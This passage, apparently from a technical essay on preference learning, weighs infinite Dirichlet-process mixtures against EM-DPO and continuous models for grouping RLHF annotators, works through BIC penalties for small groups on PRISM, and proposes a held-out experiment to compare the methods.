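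A cheaper approximation stays even closer to EM. Given the current group probabilities, let N_k be the expected number of annotators in group k. The fraction V_k broken off for that group then has a

Beta(1 + N_k, ψ + N_(k+1) + N_(k+2) + …)

distribution. With expected numbers of 60, 30, 9 and 1 and ψ = 1, the average shares are 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01, almost the same as in EM. A developer could therefore keep the same weighted training and change only the update for the shares. Like EM, this approximation can settle on one poor grouping, and it would then understate the uncertainty about the number of groups.

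### A developer can serve only a few policies

EM-DPO trains a policy for each group, and a company may not want to maintain dozens of language models. A small K keeps that number low, though no author seems to give this as the reason for fixing K.

The number of groups in an analysis need not equal the number of policies. A developer could fit an infinite mixture, find twelve groups, and merge those with similar rewards until three remain, one for each policy. The developer could also see from the fit how much worse off each merger would leave the annotators involved, which is harder to see if the analysis starts with K = 3.

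Separate policies may not be necessary either. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) trains a single policy that takes as extra input a description of the user, inferred from a few comparisons. A group's weights could be used as that input instead. Bose and colleagues also point to earlier work that trains one language model for each basic reward and combines the models for any mix of weights. A system could also generate several responses from one language model and pick the best according to the user's group, which needs no extra policy.

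### Benchmarks have a known number of groups

Most of the experiments on MaxMin-RLHF, EM-DPO and MiCRo used groups that the experimenters had chosen in advance, as did those of Poddar and colleagues and *MoPLEx*. When researchers know K, they can give it to the algorithm, so a method that infers K cannot do better. This has probably reduced interest in inferring K, although no author says so.

On the Persona data, *MoPLEx* found no significant gain from raising the number of groups, K, above 12. This suggests that extra groups do little harm to accuracy when the true groups are known, but it does not show how to choose K for real annotators. Their true groups, if any exist, are unknown, so a benchmark would have to score how well a model predicts their choices instead of how well it recovers group labels.

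### What an infinite mixture would add

A fit with K = 8 returns eight groups even if six or ten would explain the data equally well. An infinite mixture gives a probability for each possible number of groups. Those probabilities still depend on ψ and on the model inside the groups, but an analyst can vary both to see how the probabilities change. A developer deciding whether a minority deserves its own reward model could then see how strongly the data support the claim that the minority exists.

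An infinite mixture would also give small groups a better chance. Suppose we fit 50 weights per group to PRISM and choose K by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). Each new group adds 51 parameters, so it must raise the log-likelihood by (51/2) × log 1,391 = 185. Ten annotators supply about 193 comparisons, and predicting all of them perfectly instead of at random raises the log-likelihood by only 134. BIC will therefore reject a group of ten if the existing groups predict its members no worse than chance. The new group also reduces the other groups' shares of the annotators, which lowers the log-likelihood by about 60 for a group of ten. With this included, the smallest group BIC could accept has about 23 members.

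An infinite mixture averages over the group's possible weights instead of subtracting a fixed penalty. With standardized features and a prior under which rewards typically differ by about 1, this averaging lowers the log-likelihood for the group of ten by roughly 30 units, compared with 185 under the fixed penalty. Both methods reduce it by almost the same amount for the group's share.

Choosing K by held-out prediction avoids the BIC penalty but can still miss small groups. Ten annotators are 0.7% of the sample. If giving them their own group raised accuracy on their comparisons from 50% to 80%, overall accuracy would rise by only 0.2 percentage points, which could easily go undetected in a test on a few thousand comparisons.

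An infinite mixture gives the probability that a new annotator fits no known group, which is the benefit hardest to get from other methods. In the earlier example of a judge who disagreed with both existing groups, this probability reached 0.81 after ten answers. A finite mixture with only those two groups would instead give a 97% probability that the judge belonged to the group of 39, even though its members usually made the opposite choices. EM has to divide each annotator among the existing groups because the probabilities must add up to one.

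A continuous model might also flag such an annotator by placing them far from everyone else, but it would need a separate rule for how far is too far. A developer could use the probability of a new group to decide when to ask more questions. Choosing those questions well would help. In simulated robotics tasks, Poddar and colleagues reached the same performance with half as many comparisons when they picked the ones most informative about z.

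An infinite mixture may not predict better than a finite one. In the earlier test on film viewers, the infinite mixture DPM3 and a finite mixture with two groups did equally well. For an annotator who clearly belongs to a large group, the two should make nearly identical predictions. If tastes vary smoothly, LoRe or a continuous z may well predict better than either, since an infinite mixture can only approximate a smooth range by adding groups.

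Better predictions of choices might not produce much better responses, either. Raj cites Rezk and colleagues (2025), who found a rank correlation of only 0.08 to 0.31 between a reward model's accuracy on pairs and the accuracy of the resulting policy on a benchmark of personal preferences.

### An experiment on real annotators

PRISM is large enough for a fair test and has the necessary identifiers. A researcher could run the test in five rounds, each time training on four fifths of the 1,391 people and testing on the rest. The researcher would give the models 0, 2, 5 or 10 comparisons from each test person and use them to predict a fixed set of about nine others. Every method should use the same frozen features, compressed to about 50 numbers using only the training people's data.

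The main rivals would be:

- a single Bradley–Terry model;
- EM with K from 1 to 20, chosen by predicting held-out answers from the training people;
- LoRe or variational preference learning, with B or the length of z chosen in the same way.

The infinite mixture should estimate ψ, and the researcher should repeat the fit with several priors and starting points. Both kinds of mixture should also allow for careless answers. Chawla and colleagues do this by giving each group a probability α of choosing at random, so that

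P(A beats B) = α/2 + (1 − α)/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

Log loss is the best main measure because it penalizes confident mistakes. Accuracy is a useful addition. With about 13,000 predictions over the five rounds, an accuracy near 64% would have a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, or somewhat more because answers from the same person are correlated. The researcher should also report results for the tenth of people whom each method predicts worst, since an average can hide poor predictions for a small group.

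PRISM has no correct answers for checking the claims about groups, but two additions would test them. To test small groups, the researcher could replace the answers of 20 randomly chosen people with simulated choices from one unusual set of weights. In some runs these people would be in the training data, and the researcher would check whether each mixture gives them their own group. In other runs they would all be new, and the infinite mixture should give them a high probability of fitting no known group while giving most real people a low one. For a fair comparison on the same task, EM should be given a simple rule that flags anyone whose answers are improbable under all of its groups.

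To test the number of groups, the researcher could simulate a complete set of answers from the fitted continuous model, in which tastes vary smoothly, and fit the infinite mixture to them. If this gives about as many groups as the real data did, the number is not evidence that real annotators fall into distinct types. Because PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, the researcher could also check whether the groups differ in taste or only in the topics they asked about.

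The prediction test would count against the infinite mixture if EM or a continuous model had an equal or lower log loss however many answers the models were given. That result would not be decisive, because the mixture's main advantages are not in prediction. But if the simple rule for EM also detected the 20 unusual people as well as the mixture did, and the number of groups changed with the prior or matched the smooth simulation, an infinite mixture would give alignment researchers little benefit for the extra work.
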